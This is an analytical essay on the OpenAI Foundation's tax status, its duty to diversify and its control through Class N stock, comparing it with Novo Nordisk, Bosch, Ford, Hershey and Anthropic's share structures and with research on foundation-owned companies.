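Total support includes gifts, interest and dividends. Public support includes gifts, but each private donor's gifts count only up to 2% of total support. Gifts from governments and other publicly supported charities count in full. The test ignores gains from selling investments.

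From 2020 to 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit received $7,693,730 in gifts and $1,175,096 in interest and similar income. It counted every gift as public support, so public support made up 86.75% of the total. In 2024 it received $4,433 in gifts.

The 2% cap was about $177,000 per donor, and the return deducted nothing for donors above it. More than $5 million of the gifts arrived in 2023, so if it all came from private donors, there were at least 29 of them. It more likely came from other public charities, which include the sponsors of donor-advised funds, accounts through which many wealthy people give. If one private donor had given the whole $5 million directly, the score would have been about 32%, just below the threshold.

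A charity that scores between 10% and a third can still qualify on other evidence, such as regular public fundraising and a board that represents the community. A charity that passes in one year also keeps its status for the next.

After the recapitalization, some commentators speculated that the Foundation had become a private foundation. The tax scholar Aprill argues in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it still qualifies as a public charity. The New York Times, which had seen the 2025 filing, also described the Foundation as "not private", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

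The $130 billion stake probably didn't affect the test, because the Foundation received the shares in exchange for rights it already held. If the IRS treated part of the stake as a gift from a few investors, that part would increase total support but add little to public support. The Foundation could then argue that the gift was an "unusual grant", which the test excludes. According to Cal State LA's summary of the conditions, the charity's public support must have attracted the gift, and the gift must be unusual or unexpected in size and large enough to endanger the charity's status.

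### Share sales and the public support test

The Foundation could sell $25 billion of shares without changing its public support percentage, because the gains don't count in the calculation. Interest and dividends lower the percentage. To stay at one-third, the Foundation needs $1 of public gifts for every $2 of that income.

If the Foundation sold $1 billion of shares and held the cash for a year at 4%, it would earn $40 million in interest. Adding that to the 2020–2024 figures would cut the score from 87% to about 16%. The Foundation would then need roughly $13 million more in public gifts to bring the score back to a third. OpenAI's wealthy employees could easily give that much, but because of the 2% cap, at least 11 of them would have to contribute.

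Large dividends would be much harder to offset. If the company paid a yearly dividend of 1% of its November value, the Foundation would need nearly $1.4 billion a year in public gifts. So although dividends would protect the Foundation's votes, they would endanger the tax status that lets it hold them.

Diversifying causes a similar problem. If the Foundation moved $25 billion into shares and bonds yielding 3%, each year it would earn $750 million and need $375 million in public gifts. It could reduce that figure by choosing investments that pay little income, or by spending the money soon after each sale. It will need new gifts in any case, because the $5 million from 2023 drops out of the five-year calculation in 2028.

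### What would happen if the Foundation failed the test

If the Foundation failed the public support test two years in a row, it would become a private foundation unless it qualified as a public charity on another basis. The most obvious alternative is to become a supporting organisation, but the simplest version would require the charities it supports to appoint most of its board. Those charities would then control the Foundation and, through it, the company.

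Another version leaves the board independent, but the 20% limit applies again unless the US Treasury grants an exemption. It also requires the Foundation to pay out at least 3.5% of its investment assets each year, or about $4.9 billion based on its equity at the end of 2025. A third version avoids both the limit and the payout requirement, but the Foundation would have to work so closely with other charities that it was effectively doing part of their work.

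As a private foundation, the OpenAI Foundation would face a higher minimum payout. At 5% of the $140.2 billion of equity reported by EconoTimes, the minimum would be about $7 billion a year, roughly 170 times what the Foundation gave in 2025. It would also pay a 1.39% tax on investment income, including gains, which would be at most about $350 million on a $25 billion share sale.

The limit on voting stock would do more damage. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a foundation that holds 20% of the voting power but is permitted only 11% has an excess of 9%. The regulation normally measures voting power by the power to elect directors, so a class of stock that elects three of a company's eight directors has 37.5% of the voting power, however many shares it contains.

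Class N stock would almost certainly count as voting stock under this test. The Foundation owns the whole class and uses it to choose every director, so it would have 100% of the voting power. If the IRS instead counted the votes that other shareholders may cast, the Foundation would still have more than half. The 35% limit wouldn't help either, because it applies only when outsiders control the company.

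Selling every ordinary share would leave this violation in place, but surrendering the Class N stock would remove most of it. The Foundation would then hold about 22% of the votes through its ordinary shares, and it could comply by selling about 2% of the company, or more if the Foundation's insiders also owned shares. It would keep nearly all its wealth but lose control of the board.

The Foundation might not get five years to comply. That period starts when a foundation's holdings change for a reason other than a purchase, and a charity that fails the support test may not have changed its holdings. The tax would also be hard to calculate, because Class N stock has no known claim on the company's profits and the IRS would have to value control alone.

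### Whether the business counts as charitable work

The Foundation's one remaining good argument would be that the company's business is related to its charitable purpose. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 26* applies the limit to businesses that are "not substantially related" to a foundation's charitable purpose, so a museum's foundation can own a company that prints art books. Raising money for a foundation doesn't make a business related to its purpose, so the Foundation couldn't base this argument on the grants that its shares might one day fund.

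OpenAI has long described its business as a way of carrying out its mission. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had changed its structure to pursue that mission while competing with for-profit companies. The nonprofit's 2024 tax return lists the video model Sora and the free release of the o1-mini model among its accomplishments.

The IRS could answer that selling office software or advertising does little to make AGI benefit everyone. It could also quote the company's president, Greg Brockman, who said that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it" (cited in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*). The argument is probably strongest for AI research and safety testing and weakest for consumer products, but the company does all of these in one business. If the Foundation relied on this argument, it would seriously risk losing control of the company.

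If the argument succeeded, it would also remove the shares from the 5% payout calculation, which excludes assets a foundation uses directly for its charitable purpose.

### The duty to diversify

A charity's directors must manage its investments with the care of a prudent person. Nearly every state, including California and Delaware, has adopted a version of the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act. Under the model act, a charity must diversify its investments unless it reasonably decides that, because of special circumstances, not diversifying would serve its purposes better. It must also decide, within a reasonable time after receiving property, whether to keep it. By December 2026 the Foundation had owned its shares for more than 13 months.

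The act does not cap the share of a charity's portfolio that can be in any one investment. It requires directors to consider whether an asset has a "special relationship or special value" to the charity's purposes. It also exempts assets that a charity holds mainly to carry out its purpose rather than as an investment, such as a museum's paintings.

Class N stock fits that exemption well, since its main use is to control the company, but the ordinary shares fit it poorly. They add only a little protection for directors, and Bret Taylor described them as a source of money when the Foundation received them. Because its control is separate from its wealth, the Foundation has a much weaker legal case for keeping all its ordinary shares than a charity that would lose control by selling.

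The Foundation's directors could still argue that they expect OpenAI to outperform other investments, or that a quick sale would lower the price. Both are legitimate reasons to sell gradually, but weaker reasons to keep nearly everything in one loss-making company for years.

The following figures are based on the Foundation's $275 billion stake at the November 2026 price. They assume that the Foundation sells shares without a discount and keeps all the proceeds in assets that hold their value.

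| What the Foundation does first | Total if the company's value halves | Total if it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every share | $137.5 billion | $550 billion |
| Sells $25 billion | $150 billion | $525 billion |
| Sells half its stake | $206 billion | $412.5 billion |

Selling $25 billion of shares now would reduce the Foundation's loss by only $12.5 billion if the share price then halved, but it would secure all the money for its largest promise. Raising that sum after a halving would take 4% of the company, instead of 2% at today's price. After a 90% fall, it would take 20%, nearly the Foundation's entire ordinary stake. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90% after the dot-com bubble, although the business later flourished.

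The Foundation's warrant would probably lose more than half its value if the company's value halved. If the share price had halved at the end of 2025 from a level close to October's, it would have needed to grow by about 22% a year, instead of 17%, to reach the level at which the warrant pays.

### When the state can block a sale

In most states the public cannot sue a charity for misusing its assets, so the attorney general does so on its behalf. An attorney general can investigate the charity, or sue to stop a transaction, recover losses or remove directors. Courts usually defer to directors who are informed and have no personal interest in a decision, so an attorney general needs more than a belief that a sale is unwise.

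A low price is one possible ground for challenging a sale, especially if an insider benefits. Selling shares to the company would invite this challenge because the two boards overlap heavily. Federal tax law also penalises insiders who buy assets from a public charity for less than the assets are worth. If a Foundation director bought $100 million of shares for $80 million, the director would owe a $5 million tax, and another $40 million if they failed to repay the $20 million benefit in time.

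A court could also block a sale that abandoned the charity's purpose. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, made this argument against OpenAI's earlier plan to end nonprofit control. It described the nonprofit's primary purpose as controlling how OpenAI developed AI, which the nonprofit would no longer do if it became a wealthy grant-making foundation. That reasoning applies directly to giving up the Class N stock, even for a very high price, but hardly applies to selling ordinary shares, since the Foundation would keep its power over the board.

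States sometimes want a charity to keep its shares rather than sell them to diversify or fund spending. In 2002 Pennsylvania's attorney general persuaded a court to stop the charitable trust that controlled Hershey from selling the chocolate company. California and Delaware have more specific tools for OpenAI, because their 2025 agreements with the Foundation require notice before it gives up control. California law also requires the state's own charities to give 20 days' notice before selling substantially all their assets. That law may not bind a Delaware corporation like the Foundation, and selling $25 billion of shares would use only about 9% of its stake, far short of substantially all its assets.

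### When the state can force a sale

An attorney general who wanted the Foundation to sell shares would have a harder case. The directors could defend a decision to wait until the company goes public, particularly if they had recorded their reasons and set a timetable. A court would be more likely to intervene if the directors had never considered diversifying, or had kept the shares to protect OpenAI's staff and investors from a fall in the share price.

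Courts have held people who manage others' money liable for losses from keeping too much of it in one stock. In *Matter of Janes* (1997), New York's highest court held a bank liable for about $4 million because it had kept an estate's Kodak shares as they lost most of their value. The shares had made up 71% of the estate's stock portfolio, and charities were among the beneficiaries who lost money. The bank was an executor, and courts often judge executors more strictly than the directors of a charitable corporation. The ruling also came long after the loss, too late to prevent it.

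Federal law puts some pressure on public charities to spend, though it sets no minimum payout. Since 1964 the IRS has expected a charity's work to be "commensurate in scope" with its financial resources, but it has never set a percentage and rarely enforces the rule. The IRS would have a weak case against the Foundation over its low giving in 2025, because the Foundation had only just received its shares. It would have a stronger case if giving stayed that low for years after the company went public, when the directors could no longer say the shares were hard to sell.

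## How other foundations and Anthropic separate votes from wealth

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns 28% of the drug company Novo Nordisk and casts 77% of the votes. The Robert Bosch Stiftung owns 94% of the German engineering group Bosch and casts none. Both fund their grants largely from dividends, which OpenAI cannot afford to pay. The Ford Foundation and Anthropic are closer comparisons. The Ford Foundation sold all its shares in the carmaker while the Ford family kept control, and Anthropic's founders can give away most of their shares without losing their joint majority of the general shareholder vote.

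### Shares with ten votes

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic and Wegovy, has two classes of shares with the same claim on profits, but an A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all the A shares through its investment company, Novo Holdings, along with about 180 million of the publicly traded B shares.

Suppose a foundation holds a fraction *x* of a company's capital in ten-vote shares, and everyone else holds one-vote shares. Its fraction of the votes is

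10*x* / (10*x* + 1 − *x*).

Novo Nordisk's A shares carry ten times as many votes as its B shares, so they hold 76% of the votes with 24.1% of the capital. The Foundation's B shares bring its total to about 77.3% of the votes. With this ten-to-one ratio, a holder of the high-vote shares keeps a majority of the votes as long as it owns more than one-eleventh of the capital, or 9.1%.

The Foundation's charter bars it from selling the A shares, but it could sell all its B shares and lose only 1.3 percentage points of the vote. At DKK 300 a share, that would raise about DKK 54 billion, more than five years of grants at the 2024 rate. Dividends have made such a sale unnecessary. Novo Nordisk paid DKK 11.40 a share for 2024, or about DKK 14 billion on the Foundation's stake, and the Foundation awarded about DKK 10 billion in grants that year. Novo Holdings has also raised cash by selling B shares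 back to the company during buybacks, while keeping its percentage stake roughly the same.

The Foundation used its votes in 2025, after Novo Nordisk lost ground to the American drug maker Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk's share price fell by more than half. The company's board wanted to add a few directors, while the Foundation wanted a much larger change. On 21 October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced that they would leave. The only one of the eight shareholder-elected directors to stay was the head of Novo Holdings. On 14 November shareholders made Lars Rebien Sørensen chair. He already chaired the Foundation and had once been the company's chief executive.

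Other shareholders could not have stopped this, because they had less than a quarter of the votes. The change took 24 days from announcement to election, which shows that an owner with a minority of the capital can replace a board quickly. But the Foundation was acting to repair a business in which it had lost a great deal of money, so its interests were much closer to those of other shareholders than the OpenAI Foundation's would be if it replaced directors to delay a profitable model.

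The Hershey Trust also has shares with ten votes each. It supports a school for poor children founded by the chocolate maker Milton Hershey. In 2002 it held about 31% of his company's shares and 77% of the votes, and more than half of its assets were in the company. That July the trustees decided to diversify by selling the whole controlling stake, and Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30.

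The company's workers and its home town feared that a buyer would close factories. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale, and the court temporarily blocked it in September. The trustees then rejected a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum company Wrigley by ten votes to seven. Later that year the state passed a law that requires trustees to consider the community before they sell control of such a company.

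The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008) estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth, including about $850 million of the trust's. They concluded that the attorney general had protected the town at the expense of the children. Their estimate relies on share prices, so it leaves out the jobs a sale might have eliminated.

The trustees could have reduced the risk without giving up control by selling ordinary one-vote shares, which the trust also owned. In 2023 it sold a million of them to the company for about $240 million. OpenAI's Foundation is freer to sell ordinary shares, because its power to appoint directors does not depend on any of them.

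Such arrangements are harder to maintain when a company grows, because it issues new shares. Until 2007 the Carlsberg Foundation's charter required it to own at least 51% of the Danish brewer, so Carlsberg could sell few new shares unless the Foundation bought about half of them. The Foundation then relaxed the rule to require only a quarter of the capital and 51% of the votes. In 2008 Carlsberg raised about DKK 30 billion from shareholders to help buy a large rival's breweries.

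### Charities that own the wealth and have no votes

At Bosch, a separate partnership, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG, casts 93% of the votes but owns about 0.01% of the capital. Its partners are current and former Bosch executives and outside business people, who choose their own successors. The founder's family holds most of the remaining capital and the other 7% of the votes.

The Stiftung (German for "foundation") is funded by dividends, and the company decides their size. Bosch usually distributes only a small part of its profit and reinvests the rest, so the Stiftung's income is modest for the owner of 94% of a group with annual sales of about €90 billion. The Stiftung can't vote for a higher dividend, and it can't easily sell its stake because Bosch is unlisted.

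In September 2025 Bosch announced it would cut 13,000 jobs, mostly in its German car-parts business. The charity that owned nearly all the company had no vote on the decision, so it did not have to weigh its income against its reputation. But a charity that held OpenAI shares on the same terms would have no say over safety.

The outdoor clothing company Patagonia adopted a similar split in 2022. Its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family put all the voting stock, 2% of the total, in the Patagonia Purpose Trust. They gave the other 98%, which has no votes, to the Holdfast Collective, an environmental nonprofit. Patagonia expected to pay the nonprofit about $100 million a year from its profits. The nonprofit's tax category lets it lobby freely and exempts it from the US limit on business holdings.

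### How the Ford Foundation sold out

Before 1956 the Ford Foundation owned about 88% of the Ford Motor Company in non-voting shares. By leaving it those shares, Henry Ford and his son Edsel had kept the voting shares in the family and avoided a huge inheritance tax bill. The Foundation depended on Ford's dividends, and almost all its wealth was in one unlisted company, as the OpenAI Foundation's is today.

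In December 1955 the Ford Foundation promised about $500 million to colleges, hospitals and medical schools. The next month it sold 10.2 million Ford shares to the public at $64.50 each, for a total of $658 million, in what was then the largest stock offering in history. These shares were a little over a fifth of its holding, and it disposed of the rest in stages by 1974.

The New York Stock Exchange would not list shares without votes, so the Ford Foundation's shares gained votes when it sold them. To protect the family's voting power, Ford Motor Company gave the family's Class B shares 40% of the votes and the public shares 60%, regardless of how many public shares existed. The family still casts 40% of the votes with less than 2% of the capital.

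Those votes depend on a minimum holding. The family has about 71 million Class B shares. If that number falls below about 61 million, their part of the vote drops to 30%, and below about 34 million each share carries only one vote. A clause like this would make OpenAI's Class N stock much less secure.

Selling its shares gave the Ford Foundation an independent endowment but also ended most of the family's influence over it. Henry Ford II, Edsel's son, resigned from the Foundation's board in 1976, complaining that its staff had little appreciation of the capitalism that had paid for their work.

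### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and is one of OpenAI's main competitors, is also a Delaware PBC. It went public in November 2026 with a structure that gives votes and wealth to different holders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the SEC before the listing, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on the company's value | Votes |
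|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's charitable fund | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
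| E | Employees other than the founders | None | A few limited matters |

Anthropic's Class N shares have economic value but no votes, while OpenAI's Class N shares carry the votes that choose the board and have no known claim on profits.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, none with a financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes an original design in which the trust would elect a gradually increasing number of directors. By October 2026 it chose four of the seven directors, according to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a Wall Street Journal article.

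The trustees have no authority over the company's daily management or strategy, according to the filing discussed in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). To change a decision about a model, they would have to persuade or replace directors. OpenAI's Foundation can do that too, but its Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release directly.

Class F is a single share. Like OpenAI's Class N, it carries as many votes as it needs to keep its majority. The founders use it to elect the directors the trust doesn't choose and to decide most other shareholder votes.

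Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F vote, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). If fewer than four agree, the share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. For example, if the founders split three to three on a proposal, with one abstaining, and 60% of the Class A votes are in favour, then 60% of the Class F votes also count in favour, so the public shareholders would decide the result.

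A merger would normally need both the board's approval and a shareholder vote, so the trust's directors and the founders could each block a sale that the other wanted. At OpenAI, the Foundation holds both powers because it appoints the whole board and a sale requires its consent.

### How Anthropic's control rights can end

Class F disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic's board would then divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms. Shareholders would normally have to win elections in at least two separate years to replace most of the board, and they would still not choose the trust's directors.

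Class T has no expiry date, but other holders can change or end the trust's powers. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could terminate the arrangement (Fortune, 2026). Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes two routes for amending the trust, one of which requires 85% of the voting power. Holders of just over 15% could have blocked a change by that route.

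According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust after the listing. The employees' Class E shares vote on only a few matters, probably including changes to the trust. The trust is therefore more exposed than the OpenAI Foundation, whose Class N rights nobody can remove without its consent. But the people who could overrule the trust include thousands of employees, while a majority of the OpenAI Foundation's board could surrender the Foundation's Class N stock after notifying the attorneys general.

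Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T stock. KSL reports that if someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission obtained it, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose. This safeguard is weak because the new holder could replace most of the directors, and directors of a public benefit corporation have wide discretion in balancing the mission against profit.

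Outsiders have had trouble checking the terms. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public in early October. Under the certificate at that time, converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stock. The post therefore concluded that any means of overriding the trust had to be in the unpublished agreement.

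A vacancy had already weakened the trust. Jay Kreps, one of the four directors it had chosen, resigned in May 2026, and by early October the trustees had not replaced him. That left the board with three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break most ties. The trust still had the right to appoint a majority, but because it had not filled the seat, its appointees could not outvote the rest of the board.

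### The founders' pledges and the company's fund

Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. According to Lichtenberg, each holds about 240 million Class A shares. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November 2026, each founder's shares were worth about $21 billion and each pledge about $17 billion. Together, the pledges were worth nearly $120 billion, almost five times what the OpenAI Foundation has promised to spend.

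If the founders gave all of that away, they would own just under 2% of the company. They would still control 50.1% of the general vote, because the voting power of Class F does not depend on how many Class A shares they own. The charities that received the shares, or the investors who bought them, would get votes within the other 49.9%.

Founders appear to need only a very small minimum holding to keep their say in the Class F vote. Lichtenberg reports that they can give away up to 98% of their shares and still keep it. At that limit, each would have 4.8 million shares, worth about $430 million, and all seven together would own about 0.2% of Anthropic.

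The Anthropic founders' pledges are personal promises, and each founder can choose when and where to give. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity that already owns its shares, so its directors can't keep them for private use however long they wait. Anthropic's founders may give more, but attorneys general have far less power to make them give.

In October, Anthropic also committed 5% of its shares to its own institution for giving, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. Like the OpenAI Foundation's warrant, these additions would give charity a larger fraction of the company as its value grows. They can begin at a much smaller rise in value than the warrant's tenfold threshold, but Anthropic's board decides whether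 to make them.

The fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $75 billion at the November closing price. The fund has no votes, so it could sell $25 billion of the shares without losing any. Shares sold to an unaffiliated buyer would convert to Class A, and the buyer's votes would slightly dilute those of other Class A holders but would not change the founders' 50.1%.

Anthropic owns the fund outright and set it up as a limited liability company instead of a charity so that it could choose freely between donating to nonprofits and paying people directly. It says the shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving. This flexibility means giving up outside supervision, and Anthropic's management ultimately controls how the money is spent. An independent charity could criticise the company or fund research that hurt its business. The OpenAI Foundation could in principle do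 the same to OpenAI, although nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board.

### The arrangements compared

| Holder | Share of capital | Share of votes | Source of money for giving | What happened under strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | 28% | 77% | Dividends, other investments and some share sales | Replaced most of the company's board in 2025 |
| Robert Bosch Stiftung | 94% | None | Dividends | Had no vote on the job cuts of 2025 |
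| Ford Foundation before 1956 | About 88% | None | Dividends, then share sales | Sold all its shares by 1974 |
| Hershey Trust in 2002 | About 31% | 77% | Dividends and other investments | A court stopped the sale of control |
| Holdfast Collective (Patagonia) | 98% | None | Dividends | No major test yet |
| Anthropic's founders, after their pledged gifts | Just under 2% | 50.1% of the general vote | Gifts or sales of their own shares | No major test since the listing |
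| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects most directors | Makes no grants | A vacancy left its appointees without a majority in 2026 |

### Research on foundation-owned companies

Economists long expected foundation-controlled companies like Novo Nordisk to do badly, because a foundation has no owners who gain from higher profits, nobody can take it over, and its directors choose their own successors. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has spent three decades testing that prediction in Denmark, where foundations control several of the largest companies.

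Thomsen and Caspar Rose (2004) compared foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange with other listed companies. The foundation-owned companies did no worse on share returns, accounting profits, or market value relative to assets.

Later work included unlisted companies. Thomsen and colleagues (2018) found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other companies. According to a widely quoted figure from this research, about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of others.

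Selection could explain much of that gap. A founder usually gives a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, while many other companies fail within a few years of starting. Suppose ownership has no effect on survival, and every company has a 10% chance of failing in each of its first ten years and a 1% chance in each later year. About 26% of new companies would survive for 40 years. If foundations received only companies that were already ten years old, 67% of those would survive the next 40.

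Researchers can compare companies of the same age, size and industry, but they can't easily measure why a founder chose a foundation. A founder who cares about the company's long-term survival may have built a more cautious business in the first place. Companies that need a lot of outside capital are also less likely to be owned by foundations. The Danish results are good evidence that foundation ownership doesn't ruin an established company, but only weak evidence that it improves one.

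The legal scholar Henry Hansmann and Thomsen partly avoided this problem by comparing foundations with one another instead of with other owners. Their 2013 paper covered 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They measured "managerial distance", which combines several signs of how separate a foundation's board is from the company's management, including how many people serve on both the foundation's board and the company's. Companies performed better where the distance was greater.

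Hansmann and Thomsen's explanation is that directors who stand apart from a company judge it more as an outside owner would. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because a foundation may put its own people on the company's board when the business is in trouble. At Novo Nordisk, for example, the foundation's chair took over the company's board after the share price collapsed, so a researcher would see a weak company and a small managerial distance in the same year.

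Even with that doubt, the finding matters for OpenAI because nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which is about as little managerial distance as a foundation can have. The study measured financial performance, not safety, but its explanation should apply at least as strongly to safety decisions, where directors may have to reject a plan they approved a week earlier in their other role. The Foundation could appoint more directors who don't sit on the company's board without changing how many shares it owns.

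### Applying these lessons to OpenAI

OpenAI needs far more outside capital than most of the companies in the Danish research, and it has no profits to distribute. The dividends and buybacks that bring cash to other foundations are therefore of limited use to its Foundation for now.

Separating votes from capital, as other foundations do, also suits OpenAI, and its version is stronger than most. If the Foundation had ten-vote shares instead of Class N stock, its 22% of the capital would carry about 74% of the votes. It would lose its voting majority once sales and dilution reduced its share of the capital below 9.1%. Class N stock has no known minimum stake of this kind.

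The Ford Foundation is the best precedent for raising the money. It made a large public promise, sold part of its stake when Ford listed, and sold the rest over 18 years. If the OpenAI Foundation sold the same fraction of its $275 billion stake in a listing, it would raise about $60 billion, more than twice what it has promised. But Ford was a mature, profitable company that didn't need the proceeds, while OpenAI will want most of the money raised in its own listing.

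Existing shareholders may sell only a small part of the shares offered in a listing. In its listing, Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion, but existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million of them, for about $2 billion. On similar terms, the OpenAI Foundation would have to wait until its lock-up ended to raise most of its $25 billion.

The Foundation could also reorganise control along the lines of Bosch and Anthropic, by keeping its ordinary shares and transferring the Class N stock to a separate trust with no financial stake in OpenAI. It could then sell shares without its investment decisions affecting the people who oversee the company. The change would also reduce the danger from the US limit on private foundations' business holdings.

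Such a transfer would have serious drawbacks. Like any surrender of the Class N stock, it could weaken oversight by the attorneys general and the powers of the Safety and Security Committee, and the Foundation would have to trust people it could no longer replace. The Foundation can get much of the same benefit by keeping the Class N stock and appointing different people to the two boards.

Investors' reactions to Anthropic are encouraging for the OpenAI Foundation. In June, Fortune published a warning that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement if its structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told buyers that their votes would generally not affect any result, and it still kept about $117 billion from the offering and a private share sale on the same terms of control. The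 shares closed 7% above the offer price on 20 November.

That is only two days of trading, and some of the buyers were Anthropic's suppliers, who had other reasons to invest. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicts that pressure for profits after the listing will test the company's commitment to its mission. Investors may also trust founders who own billions of dollars of shares more than a charity whose committee can halt a product. But OpenAI would now find it harder to argue that nobody will buy shares in an AI company unless the shares come with control.

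## Whether control still works when the financial stake shrinks

If a safety decision lowered OpenAI's value by $50 billion, the Foundation would lose about $11 billion of future grant money with its current 22% stake, but only $2.5 billion with a 5% stake. Selling shares therefore reduces the Foundation's financial incentive to let a risky model go ahead. Economists who study companies usually worry about the opposite problem, that people who control a business without owning much of it may run it badly or for their own benefit. OpenAI's history so far suggests that the size of the stake matters less than who sits on the two boards, what they know, and how much the company's staff stand to lose.

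### What restraint costs the Foundation

Suppose the Foundation owns a fraction *a* of the company, and halting a model lowers the company's value by *D*. The Foundation's shares lose *aD*. Let *M* be the benefit of the halt to the mission, measured as the amount of grant money the directors would give up to get it. On this reckoning they should halt the model if

*M* > *aD*.

The table shows what happens to both sides of a $50 billion loss as the Foundation sells shares at the November 2026 price.

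| Foundation's stake | Shares sold to reach it | Foundation's loss | Other shareholders' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | None | $11 billion | $39 billion |
| 20% | $25 billion | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| 10% | $150 billion | $5 billion | $45 billion |
| 5% | $212.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $47.5 billion |
| 0% | $275 billion | None | $50 billion |

Selling enough shares to fund the $25 billion promise would reduce the money the Foundation loses by restraining the company by only a tenth or so, but it might change the directors' behaviour by more than that. If the Foundation has little cash, a fall in the share price could force it to cut programmes it has already announced. With $25 billion in cash, it could keep its largest promise even if its shares lost another $10 billion in value.

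Only lasting losses belong in *D*. If the share price drops on news of a delay and recovers before the Foundation next sells shares, the Foundation has no less money for grants.

A sale also moves the loss to other people, who may resist the decision more or less strongly depending on who they are. A pension fund can sell its shares or vote against a director, while an engineer can resign and take years of knowledge to a competitor. If the Foundation sold to outside investors, staff would own as many shares as before and have no new reason to object.

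In principle, nobody should make this calculation, because the company's directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests when they decide safety issues, and the Foundation is a stockholder. But a director could argue that curing diseases also benefits humanity, so losing $11 billion for research would harm the mission too. That argument gets weaker as the Foundation's stake gets smaller.

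### The warrant's effect on risk

The formula leaves out the Foundation's warrant, which pays only if the share price rises more than tenfold by 2040. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain warned that this condition rewards speed where caution might serve the public better, and that it could bias the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

The warrant also rewards risk-taking. Suppose a share costs $1 today, and a cautious plan would certainly make it worth $4 in 2040. A reckless plan has a one-in-five chance of making it worth $20, and otherwise leaves it worthless. An ordinary share is worth $4 on average under either plan. A warrant to buy that share at $10 pays nothing under the cautious plan, but under the reckless one it has a one-in-five chance of paying $10, or $2 on average.

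Selling ordinary shares would leave this incentive in place. A rough Black–Scholes estimate suggests that a lasting $50 billion fall in the company's value would take about $3 billion to $6 billion off the warrant. This assumes that the warrant was worth $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, that the share price has roughly doubled since October 2025, and that its annual volatility is between 40% and 60%. If restraining the company caused such a fall, a Foundation that had sold down to 5% would lose more on the warrant than on its shares.

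Delaying one model by a few weeks would hardly affect the share price in 2040, so the warrant probably has little influence on routine decisions. It would matter more if the committee had to decide whether OpenAI should abandon a profitable line of research.

### Research on controllers who own little

Lucian Bebchuk, Reinier Kraakman and George Triantis (2000) analysed companies whose controllers own only a small fraction, *a*, of the capital. Suppose a decision gives the controller a personal benefit *b* but costs the shareholders as a group *L*. The controller bears only *aL* of that cost, so they gain whenever *L* is less than *b*/*a*.

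A controller who owns half the company would accept a total loss to shareholders of up to $200 million in exchange for a personal benefit of $100 million. With 22% of the shares, the limit is about $455 million, and with 5% it is $2 billion. The potential harm grows faster and faster as the stake shrinks.

Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel (2017) argued that this problem tends to get worse over time, because founders sell shares and lose their talent for the business while keeping their votes. One of their examples is the media company Viacom. In 2016 Sumner Redstone, then 93, held about 80% of its votes with roughly 10% of its equity while his associates fought in court over whether he was mentally competent. In a later paper, Bebchuk and Kastiel found that most controllers of American companies with two classes of voting shares could cut their equity below 10% without losing control.

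Statistical studies support this. Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick (2010) examined American companies with two classes of shares between 1995 and 2002. Insiders held about 60% of the votes and 40% of the economic interest on average. Companies were worth more, relative to their assets, when insiders had a larger economic interest, and less when insiders had more votes. Stijn Claessens and colleagues (2002) found a similar pattern in 1,301 listed companies in eight East Asian economies. Value was lower when the largest shareholder's share of the votes exceeded their economic interest.

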